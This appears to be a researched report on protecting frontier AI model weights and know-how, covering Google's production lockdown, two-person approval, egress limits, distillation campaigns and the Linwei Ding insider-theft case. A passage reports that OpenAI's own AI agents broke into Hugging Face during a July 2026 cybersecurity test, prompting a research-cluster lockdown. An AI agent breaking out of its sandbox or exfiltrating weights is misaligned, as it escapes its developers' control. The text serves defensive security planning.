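A researcher with a genuine key and a laptop that passes its security checks can reach the servers. Whether the researcher, or an attacker who has taken over the laptop, can then copy the weights depends on what software the servers run, who can give them commands and how much data can leave. Google has published detailed rules for the software on its servers and for the people who maintain them. A limit on outgoing data is more useful to AI developers than to Google, because the file they most want to protect is very large.

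### How a program gets access to data at Google

On many company networks, a program that can reach a database can also read it. At Google, a program must prove its identity to other programs, and it gets an identity only if it meets rules about where its code came from. Google says its scheduling system, Borg, starts several billion containers (packages holding a program and whatever it needs to run) each week, so these checks have to be automatic.

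Suppose an engineer wants to change the program that fetches people's mail. Google Cloud describes the route such a change has to take:

1. The engineer submits the change to the company's central code store, and at least one other engineer has to approve it.
2. A build system that the engineer can't alter turns the approved code into a working program. It also signs a certificate that lists the code it used and gives a digital fingerprint of the result, so nobody can change the program afterwards without invalidating the signature.
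3. The engineer asks Borg to start the program. Binary authorization compares the certificate with the mail team's policy for its service. The policy is also code, so changing it takes a second engineer's approval too.
4. If the program meets the policy, Borg starts it and issues credentials that identify it as the mail service. If not, Borg refuses, even if the engineer normally has permission to start programs.

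Each server also has a credential, which it can decrypt only after a check confirms that it started with the right software. Borg needs the server's credential to deliver the program's credential.

When a user opens a mailbox, the program handling the request gets a short-lived ticket confirming who the user is and passes it to the storage service that holds the mail. The storage service checks the program's credentials, then checks that the program may request mail, that the ticket is genuine and that the user may read that mailbox. If an attacker took over a program that draws maps, the storage service would refuse that program's requests for mail, even if both ran in the same building.

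Google Cloud acknowledges some gaps. In an emergency, staff can start unreviewed code with an override, which alerts a central security team and the team that runs the service. Google often can't review every change that outside developers make to the open source code it uses. Two engineers can still work together to get malicious code approved, and one engineer can get it past an inattentive reviewer.

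### Giving commands without logging in

None of this would help much if an administrator could log in to a server and do anything. Google used to administer its machines over SSH, and it warns that a person with this access could change a running program or steal its credentials. Recording the session is only a partial remedy. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege* that logging the start of a session doesn't show what the person did, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the tools that record more.

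*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book of advice from Google's engineers, describes a program called a safe proxy that Google put between its staff and its servers. An engineer who wants to stop a job sends the command to the proxy, which logs it and checks that the engineer belongs to the right group. Because stopping a job is risky, the proxy waits for someone in a more senior group to approve before it runs the command and returns the output. Harmless commands, such as listing how busy the machines are, can go through without approval. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers can't normally go around the proxy.

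Google estimates that this style of administration could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated, so companies have a reason to adopt it even if they aren't worried about spies.

Staff who need broader powers can ask for temporary membership of a group that has them. A colleague has to approve the request, and the membership usually lasts less than a day. Google's most critical services, such as the ones that manage identities, require a second person's approval even in an emergency. The one exception is a failure that locks everyone out, when one person acting alone can use keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

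Two-person approval is the part of this that AI developers have most visibly copied. It forces an attacker either to compromise a second person or to write a request that looks innocent. But Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards. They also note that a company's employees tend to use the same kind of workstation, so an attacker who can take over the requester's may be able to take over the approver's too. For very risky operations, Google has the requester confirm on a well-protected phone as well. This helps against hacked workstations but not against a dishonest requester, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

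How well approval works also depends on how specific the request is. An approver can judge whether "copy this model to that data centre" makes sense, but with "log in to the storage system for eight hours" they are mostly deciding whether to trust the colleague.

### The same rules applied to weights

A developer can protect its weights much as Google protects mail, by encrypting the file in storage and releasing the key only to the program that serves the model, once that program has proved its identity. Someone who steals a disk or administers the storage system then has only scrambled data. The encryption doesn't help against an attacker who controls the server after it has decrypted the weights. Confidential computing is meant to solve that problem.

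The developer also needs to know where all the copies are, since a thief can target the worst-guarded one. At SL2, RAND asks for all copies to be kept on a limited number of monitored systems, which it calls a prerequisite for many other controls.

Next comes the interface. Researchers ask a model questions, score its answers, train it further and study what happens inside it. They can do most of this without holding the file, if a program does the work and sends back only the results. RAND asks for such an interface at SL3. Built on the pattern of Google's safe proxies, it might look like this:

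| What the researcher wants | What the researcher sends | What comes back | Second person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To test the model | A set of questions | Answers and a score | No |
| To train it further | Training data and settings | The name of the new model, which stays in the protected store | No |
| To study its internals | A list of measurements | Those measurements, up to a size limit | Above the limit |
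| To move it to another data centre | The model's name and an approved destination | A confirmation | Yes |

Such an interface would ease a dispute among RAND's experts. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights without cutting the number of people who have access to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. With a good interface, hundreds of people could work with a model while only a handful could read the raw weight file.

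### Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions

Anthropic's two-person approval for access to weights, with its security key, stated reason and time limit, closely resembles Google's temporary memberships. Its software allowlist is less similar to Google's binary authorization, which controls what runs on servers. Anthropic described the allowlist as a control on employees' devices, which can run only approved programs, and wrote that the list and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware." Anthropic's closest equivalent to binary authorization is a build pipeline that verifies signatures and follows SLSA, an open standard that now includes binary authorization's key ideas.

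Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing important code. In the code repositories that contain weights and security systems, some changes now need extra reviews, engineers have to sign each change cryptographically, and particular teams own the critical parts. Anthropic's model Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This makes reviews quicker, but Google's rule is valuable mainly because an attacker has to get past a second person, and an attacker may find ways to fool a model that would not fool a colleague. Anthropic's use of Claude to supplement human review seems sensible as long as people still approve the changes that could expose weights.

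OpenAI made a broader set of proposals in May 2024. OpenAI named six areas that needed work:

- AI chips that could keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip itself
- networks that could run cut off from the internet, with strong barriers between one cloud customer and another
- tighter physical security in data centres, perhaps with remote switches to isolate a site or wipe its data
- audits designed for AI
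- AI tools for defenders
- continuing research on how to break all of this

OpenAI presented these as goals that would need research and investment. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists controls already in place for unreleased weights, including encryption in storage and in transit, two-person approval, and interfaces that limit how fast anyone can use the weights. Models run in sandboxes, which are environments that confine a program, and outgoing connections are restricted by default. Most of these are standard controls that a developer could have adopted in 2024. The list doesn't include the most ambitious proposal, keeping weights encrypted all the way to the chip, though the list isn't complete.

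### Serving clusters and research clusters

How well these controls work depends on what a group of machines is for. A serving cluster, which answers customers' questions, runs a few programs that change only when the developer releases a new version, and it handles every question in roughly the same way. The developer can have a second engineer review each release, block any other program from starting, and give nobody a direct login. A serving cluster is very similar to Google's mail service, so Google's method should transfer well. A developer can also introduce the controls gradually, as Google does. New services at Google start in a mode that only logs violations, and their owners fix those violations before switching on blocking.

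Researchers use a research cluster to train and study the next model. A researcher may change an experiment's code ten times a day and run each version on chips that hold unreleased weights in memory. If 500 researchers did this and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 830 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 100 people. Without review, a researcher's code could do almost anything with the weights that the cluster allows, including copying them to another location.

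Google has run into the same problem. Google Cloud lists repeated revision of machine learning code among the few cases that don't suit human review before deployment. It says other controls compensate but doesn't describe them. In its account of its production services, Google also says that some programs must always run without binary authorization, such as an experiment with no sensitive data. Google sorts its programs into four classes by sensitivity and keeps the least trusted on separate development machines, so a flaw in an experiment can't easily spread to the machines that hold user data.

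That solution works for Google because it can keep the mail away from the experiments. The research cluster is the hard case for an AI developer because experiments on the weights need access to them. The developer can reduce the problem by running most experiments on small or old models, whose loss would matter less, and by reserving a stricter cluster for work that needs the newest model. It can also put experiments in sandboxes, though Google reports that this can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, depending on the program and the sandbox. If an experiment needs the weights, they have to be inside the sandbox too, so their protection depends on how well the sandbox limits what can leave it.

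In June 2024 OpenAI described how it secured its research clusters. Access to the storage that holds weights required approval from more than one person, and it expired. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions to staff who might otherwise ask for broad ones. Outgoing connections could go only to approved destinations, and some higher-risk tasks ran in sandboxes. Changes to the code that operates the clusters needed approval from several people, but OpenAI described no such rule for the experiments run on them. It also said it was sometimes "vital to allow exceptions."

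This arrangement proved too loose two years later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write and has added barriers so that one compromised program can't reach the internet by itself. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent permissions. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for these changes.

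Although this episode involved agents breaking out rather than a thief breaking in, a thief might be able to send weights out over the same routes to the internet. The episode suggests that a developer can tighten security on a research cluster within weeks if it accepts what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research." It also shows that code review is getting harder, because models now write much of the code that runs in these clusters, faster than people can read it. To protect research clusters, developers will therefore have to rely less on knowing what the code does and more on restricting where its output can go.

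### Egress limits

An egress limit caps the amount of data that can leave the machines holding the weights in a given time. An approved list of destinations, like OpenAI's in 2024, instead controls where data can go. Anthropic introduced an egress limit in May 2025 and called it more specific to model weights than its other controls. Rinberg and four co-authors explain that the limit relies on weights being very large and text answers being small. A developer can therefore leave enough room for the answers and still make the weights very slow to remove.

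Suppose a model has one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in 2 bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring it at 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes a hundred times as long. The last column below is based on an assumed 10% chance that the developer's alarms catch a theft on any given day.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Chance of catching the theft in time |
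|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 18% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 86% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | Over 99% |

The same mediocre alarm is nearly useless at the top of the table and very good near the bottom. But the calculation is generous to the defender because it treats each day as an independent chance to catch the thief, and a thief whom the alarms miss one day has probably found a way to avoid them the next. The times are also for sending the file at full size, and Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that compression could make it up to 16 times smaller with little loss of quality.

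To stop a theft, the developer has to notice the traffic, decide that it isn't innocent and cut the connection before the last large part of the file has gone. At 1 gigabit per second, the developer has to be able to do this at night and at weekends. OpenAI's new monitoring of its own models gives an idea of how quickly a developer could respond. OpenAI aims for the system to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A thief with a gigabit connection would have taken less than a quarter of the file in that hour. But the hour starts only when the system spots something, and the SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for about 14 months. Even a theft that took 18.5 days could finish well within that time. The limit on traffic helps most when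 it also makes the theft easier to notice. If a cluster normally uses a tenth of its allowance, a thief who uses all of it causes a tenfold jump in traffic. A more patient thief might avoid the jump by copying the file more slowly, but would have to stay hidden for much longer.

The limit also has to work when the attacker controls the servers. If those servers enforce it, the attacker may be able to switch it off. RAND therefore asks for hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, where its principle is that critical protections shouldn't depend on software alone.

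The limit is harder to set for a busy public service. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second, enough for about 6,000 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A service answering a million people at once would need about 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the whole model in under three hours. Services that send images need even more bandwidth, since a one-megabyte image takes as much room as 250,000 tokens.

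The developer can divide the service into 160 groups of machines, each with its own limit of 10 megabits per second. An attacker who controls one group again needs 18.5 days. One who controls ten would need less than two days, so the groups need different credentials and no easy route between them. The developer also has to send each new model to all the places that serve it, which would take far too long under the same limit. It therefore needs a separate, faster route, with two-person approval for each use and closer guarding than any other part of the system.

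Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) extends the idea by comparing the size of a model with all the data its servers will send out over its lifetime. If customers need less data in total than the weights contain, the developer could set an upload limit smaller than the weights, so that even an attacker with complete control of the servers couldn't send all of them over the network. A very popular model would exceed such a limit quickly. Redwood Research argues that a limit might still be a serious obstacle, because the attacker would need a substantial part of the outgoing capacity. Customers would probably notice slower answers. According to a later comment on the piece, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 do a lot of hidden work before they answer, so they probably use more computing for each token they send out than the original GPT-4 did.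 This helps the developer, because the same number of chips then produces less outgoing text.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different machines. Egress limits are awkward for a serving cluster, which has to answer the public, but reviewed software works best there. A research cluster has no customers, and its users mostly need charts, scores and logs, which are small. Its limit could therefore be far lower, provided that new models leave by the guarded route. This could make egress limits most useful on research clusters, where Google's method of relying on reviewed software is weakest.

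Anthropic called its first version of the egress limits "preliminary." It expected the limits to fall "over time" until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't yet that low in May 2025. Setting a limit had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step towards that.

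### Distillation

An egress limit has to let the model's answers through, and a competitor can learn a great deal from them. In distillation, a company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. This is a normal part of AI research, and developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

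In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that helps protect American networks, warned about this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only that June.

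According to the agencies, the companies sent their questions through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers. They also used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations," which hide where a request comes from and get around the developers' ban on users in China. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

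Production lockdown doesn't prevent any of this, because the serving program is the reviewed one, nobody logs in to a server, and the model does what the developer built it to do. An egress limit doesn't either, because the amounts of data are too small. Ten billion tokens come to about 40 gigabytes, or 2% of the 2-terabyte file in the earlier example. Spread over a year, that is about 10 kilobits per second, a thousandth of the tightest limit, at which the full file would take 18.5 days to send out.

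The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its usage limit. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. And they ask developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see, because a campaign spread across many providers may look harmless to each of them. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how much one set of credentials can be used to query a model, but a company with thousands of accounts can stay below the limit on every one. These measures have little in common with what Google built after Aurora to keep intruders out, because distillers come in as customers and the developer has to identify them among its other customers.

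Distillation also yields less than stealing the weights, because the distiller gets only an imitation of the model and still has to pay to train it. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that foreign companies can't reproduce the full abilities of American models this way, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also expected distilled models to fall behind as developers get better at detecting distillation. The imitations still seem valuable, since the agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. If Kratsios is right and developers shut distillers out, a state that has relied on distilled models will have a stronger reason to try to steal the weights.

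## Insiders, and what Google's own case shows

A state that wants a developer's weights can also look for someone who works there and can already pass the login checks. How well the remaining controls work depends on the kind of insider.

### Four kinds of insider

Careless employees can cause harm without meaning to, by clicking a malicious link in a chat message, as staff in Google's Beijing office did, or by saying too much at a conference. Google's hardware keys and device checks limit the damage from such links, but only training does much to prevent careless talk.

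A thief acts for his own benefit, usually to get a better job or start a company. Google guards against this by restricting sensitive material to the people whose work needs it, and by logging and scanning what leaves its network.

A state that recruits or coerces an employee can also supply expert advice, so the employee may know how to avoid setting off alarms. Two-person approval probably helps most here, because it works even if nobody has noticed that the employee is working for someone else. Google also automatically limits network access for staff who travel to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran.

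Zero-trust access can't stop someone who uses a false identity to get hired while working for someone else, because the company itself issues their key and laptop, and every later check confirms that they match the staff database. Vetting has to catch them before they are hired. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, lists many of Google's security measures but doesn't mention vetting applicants, though Google presumably does some.

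RAND's SL3 covers insiders such as the thief, but an employee recruited by a leading intelligence agency is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, so a developer at SL3 promises much less protection against that employee.

### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines it builds around chips from other companies, its custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Wire China, which reported on the trial, puts the total at more than 14,000 pages.

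Less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. From October 2022, he spent five months in China, where he helped the startup look for investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, which planned to sell software like what he worked on at Google. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google had controls that might have stopped him, and the indictment and the trial testimony explain how he got past them:

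| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two-factor login and device checks | Ding used his own account and the laptop Google had given him |
| Limits on who can read chip documents | His job entitled him to read them |
| Software that scans uploads | He pasted the material into Apple's Notes app and saved it as PDFs, which removed the labels the software relied on |
| An alarm for a badge and a login in different places | His intern swiped his badge in California while he was in China, and Google missed the mismatch |
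| An interview with an investigator | He signed a false statement that he had deleted everything |

Google interviewed Ding on 8 December 2023, after noticing that he had uploaded another 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, and the company suspected that he might be about to leave and take colleagues with him. Ding took the video call from China at one in the morning and denied having another job, and the investigator closed the case.

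Ding resigned on 26 December. A few days later, someone outside Google told the company that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a startup. Google suspended his access about an hour later, searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier and continued for a year. But his laptop kept working until the next morning, and he used it to delete thousands of files. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

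In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, with a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese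 entities over trade secret theft*).

### What the case proves

The indictment describes the stolen secrets as information about chips, networking and data centre software, and doesn't mention model weights. There is no sign that Ding tried to take any weights, so the case doesn't show that Google's controls protected them. He wanted to sell a system for training models, and the design documents were more useful for that than a finished model would have been.

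The case also provides little evidence about production lockdown, because Ding copied documents that engineers have to read on the company intranet to do their jobs. Google's experience is a serious warning for an AI developer if its researchers can open the weights file as easily as Ding opened a design document, but it is much less worrying if they can only send requests to a program that holds the weights.

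Ding's method would not have worked for weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to paste into a notes app. If his pages averaged 200 kilobytes, the whole collection came to about 2.8 gigabytes, or 0.14% of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. An egress limit is the control that best suits weights, but it would not have stopped Ding. At 10 megabits per second, his collection could have left in under 40 minutes, while the model would have taken 18.5 days.

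Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific." Google's security staff pointed to the volume of activity they monitor. One system records about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and another logs six million uploads and downloads a day. If the numbers were similar in 2022, Ding's files made up about one in every 1.7 million uploads and downloads. An alarm that wrongly flagged one in ten thousand would have produced about 600 false alarms a day.

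That is a fair excuse for missing the first uploads, but a poor one for closing the case in December 2023. By then Google had a named suspect and logs of everything he had uploaded. It also had an alarm designed to detect the badge trick he was using.

Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. Prosecutors said the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process," as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports, but a defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from them.

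Google learned of the main theft only because Ding had promoted his startup on a stage in Beijing. An employee working for an intelligence service would hardly do that, so the case is weak evidence about Chinese espionage. It is stronger evidence that Google's monitoring was inadequate, but one case can't show how often Google misses a thief, because thefts that it stops quietly may never reach a court.

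### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

Much of what Ding took resembles what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Their July 2026 study for RAND lists 44 ways to steal them. Most also appear among RAND's 38 attacks on weights, but six are new:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing an idea out of someone in conversation
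- looking over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a workplace
- watching or listening from inside it
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

Hardly any of these would be enough to steal a file of several terabytes, but a few sentences can convey an important idea. The study's 20 experts were most worried about human sources, including employees who let something slip by accident. They thought even a hobbyist, RAND's weakest class of attacker, could exploit a former employee.

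A weight file can stay on a few monitored servers, but a training method may exist in code, internal documents and the memories of everyone who worked on it, and the developer can't delete those memories when people leave. Ding made a similar point in August 2022, when the chairman of the Beijing startup asked him whether information about Google's intranet was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job, a claim Google's lawyers might dispute.

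Stolen know-how can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Weights give a thief a working model straight away, but a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A state that can get those methods has less need to steal weights, though weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

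Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might aim for RAND's level 4 for weights but only level 2 for insights. That seems sensible for a developer that can't do everything at once, because it can restrict access to a file much more tightly than it can restrict what its researchers say to each other.

### How insider controls work, and what they cost

**Vetting** checks whether applicants are who they claim to be, and whether they have debts, undisclosed jobs or foreign ties that someone could exploit. A company has to repeat these checks because people's circumstances can change after they are hired. Ding began talking to a recruiter in China more than a year after he joined Google. Checks can also fail. Prosecutors said that when Ding applied to a Chinese startup programme, he listed a Google vice president as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled. He downloaded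 a voice changer the day before a scheduled phone call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but the programme accepted him.

Vetting slows hiring, and some good candidates will go elsewhere. It can also badly damage trust if suspicion falls on people because of where they were born. The US government ended its China Initiative in 2022 after rights groups criticised a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. If a developer treats its Chinese researchers as suspects, they may be less willing to report approaches from foreign recruiters, and those reports are among the best warnings it could get.

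**Least access** means giving people only what their work requires. It limited Ding a little, since Google's logs show that the system denied him access to some documents in his last days there. But it can't stop someone from stealing what the job requires them to read. Researchers also lose time asking for permission and may never see a colleague's work that would have helped them. Least access does fairly little damage to trust if it depends on the job, because nobody has to feel singled out.

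**Two-person approval**, which Google uses for risky commands, takes up a colleague's time and delays urgent work. Staff are unlikely to resent a rule that also applies to their managers. Its weakness is that people do favours for each other. Ding's intern swiped his badge for him without knowing that he was raising money for a startup, and she testified that employees often swiped badges for colleagues. An approver might agree just as readily to a colleague's request to copy a model.

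**Monitoring** means looking for unusual behaviour, such as a large download or a login at a strange hour. It slows researchers less than the other controls because it can leave them free to do almost anything. But employees know that the company is watching them, and innocent people have to explain themselves after false alarms. As Ding's case shows, monitoring also needs investigators with the time and authority to look beyond the first alert.

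**Separated projects**, or compartments, keep each group from knowing a whole secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the most important principle for protecting insights, but it also hinders research the most, because new ideas often come from talking to people on other projects. At the two highest levels, they expect a developer to need isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. An AI coding assistant that can read the whole code base may also reveal one group's secrets to another, so its access has to depend on who is using it.

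Giving employees only the access they need and requiring two-person approval seem to offer the most protection for weights relative to the effort, since few people need the raw file. To protect its know-how equally well, a company would have to change how most of its researchers work.

### What developers do now

OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces," according to a November 2026 Financial Times report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

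OpenAI began some of this work earlier. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which recounts a previous Financial Times report, describes an "information tenting" policy that limits who can see sensitive algorithms and who can discuss projects in shared spaces. It also mentions fingerprint scanners at office doors and computers that never connect to the internet. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company was vetting staff more thoroughly.

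Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching for threats among its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. In a filing with US securities regulators before its 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic warned that states and competitors could put pressure on its staff. It said it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more. This doesn't mean Anthropic hired any of them, though it might not know if it had.

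These efforts go beyond anything in Google's published rebuild, and they respond to a threat that Anthropic's May 2025 protections partly left out. But it is too early to say how well they work. Former intelligence officers know how states recruit people, which an ordinary corporate security team may not. The closed-off offices probably protect know-how more than weights, because they shield conversations and screens, while the weights are on servers elsewhere. The concern about conversations is reasonable, since Constantin lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the events that made Silicon Valley take spying seriously.

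### Does being small help?

A small developer has some advantages over Google. Fewer people need access to its weights, and its investigators have less activity to review. A company a fiftieth of Google's size, whose employees behaved the same way, would log about 120,000 uploads and downloads a day. The alarm that went off 600 times a day at Google would go off 12 times, and a small team could investigate each one. People are also more likely to notice if a colleague is never there even though his or her badge is still being used to enter the building.

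Fast growth undermines these advantages. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 in a year, at least two-thirds of its staff have been there for less than a year, and their colleagues have had little time to get to know them. The company also has to vet 2,000 people while competing for many of them with rivals that may make an offer sooner. Each employee who leaves also takes some of the company's know-how with them.

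Researchers at a small company may also have broader access. Ding worked on one part of a very large system, and Google could refuse him documents about other parts. At a smaller developer, one researcher might prepare training data, change the training code and test the finished model in the same month. With so few people, it is hard to limit each researcher's access to one part of the work.

Being small therefore helps a developer protect its weights, but only if it restricts access to the raw file. Being small does much less to protect know-how. A developer should restrict access to the file early, because it is easier to keep a list of 20 people short as the company grows than to take access away from 500 researchers who have built their work around it.

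## Owned and rented data centres

Whoever operates a computer may be able to get around its access controls. Google operates its own servers, but Anthropic and OpenAI run most of their models on other companies' machines, so their security depends partly on people they don't employ.

### What ownership gives Google

Google designs and builds its own data centres, with physical defences that include vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. It also designs the server boards and network equipment, and works with suppliers to audit the parts it buys.

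Google also checks how each server starts up. An attacker who alters a server's firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system, can hide from every program that starts later. To prevent this, Google uses its Titan chips, which it described publicly in 2017. The check works roughly like this:

1. The server has a unique identity, which Google can tie to a security chip such as Titan and to the software the server started with.
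2. As the server starts, it verifies each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware.
3. The server gets its identity only if every stage passes, as DatacenterDynamics reported soon after Titan's launch.
4. With that identity, the server can obtain the credentials it needs to communicate with Google's other machines. If the check fails, it gets no credentials, and Google's automated systems repair or remove it.

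If a technician swaps a server's firmware, that server therefore shouldn't be able to fetch anything valuable. Google can also revoke a server's identity centrally if it suspects a break-in.

Savagaonkar and Porter (2017) list the other layers that Google designs or controls, including the firmware, the operating system images and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one machine among several customers. If something looks wrong at one layer, Google can investigate the layers beneath it without another company's permission.

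However, Google also buys components from other companies, including Broadcom, which supplies some of its AI chips (TPUs). DatacenterDynamics reported that some servers used other chips in place of Google's Titan security chip. Google's 2024 description of its infrastructure doesn't discuss TPUs, so it is weak evidence about the chips that hold model weights in memory.

Google also keeps some servers in buildings that other companies run, where it installs its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks, and controls the network connection. A company that rents a building can therefore keep much of the control that Google has in buildings it owns.

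### Where Anthropic's and OpenAI's models run

Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's October 2026 prospectus. Its models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. Its largest recent agreements include these:

| Date | Supplier | What Anthropic gets |
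|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPUs, with 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026 |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | Capacity at the Colossus and Colossus II sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 |
| 22 July 2026 | AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting in the first half of 2027 |

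A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the dates of the Microsoft and Google deals, and Tom's Hardware gives the TPU figure. Willison (2026) quotes the SpaceX terms from SpaceX's filing. AMD and Anthropic announced their deal jointly (AMD, 2026). Some of this capacity doesn't exist yet, but in April Anthropic was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

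Anthropic is also setting up sites of its own, in a programme called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic leases the chips and has other companies run dedicated facilities for them, the first of which opened in 2026. Fluidstack is one of those companies. Forlini puts Anthropic's rent for the programme at $125.2 billion over five years, under agreements that began around 30 September. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a related financing plan in which a special-purpose company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. So even at these sites, Anthropic may depend on one company that owns the chips and another that runs the building.

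OpenAI has long relied on Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data centre programme whose first site, in Abilene, Texas, runs on Oracle's cloud. On 6 October it agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). In November it signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon.

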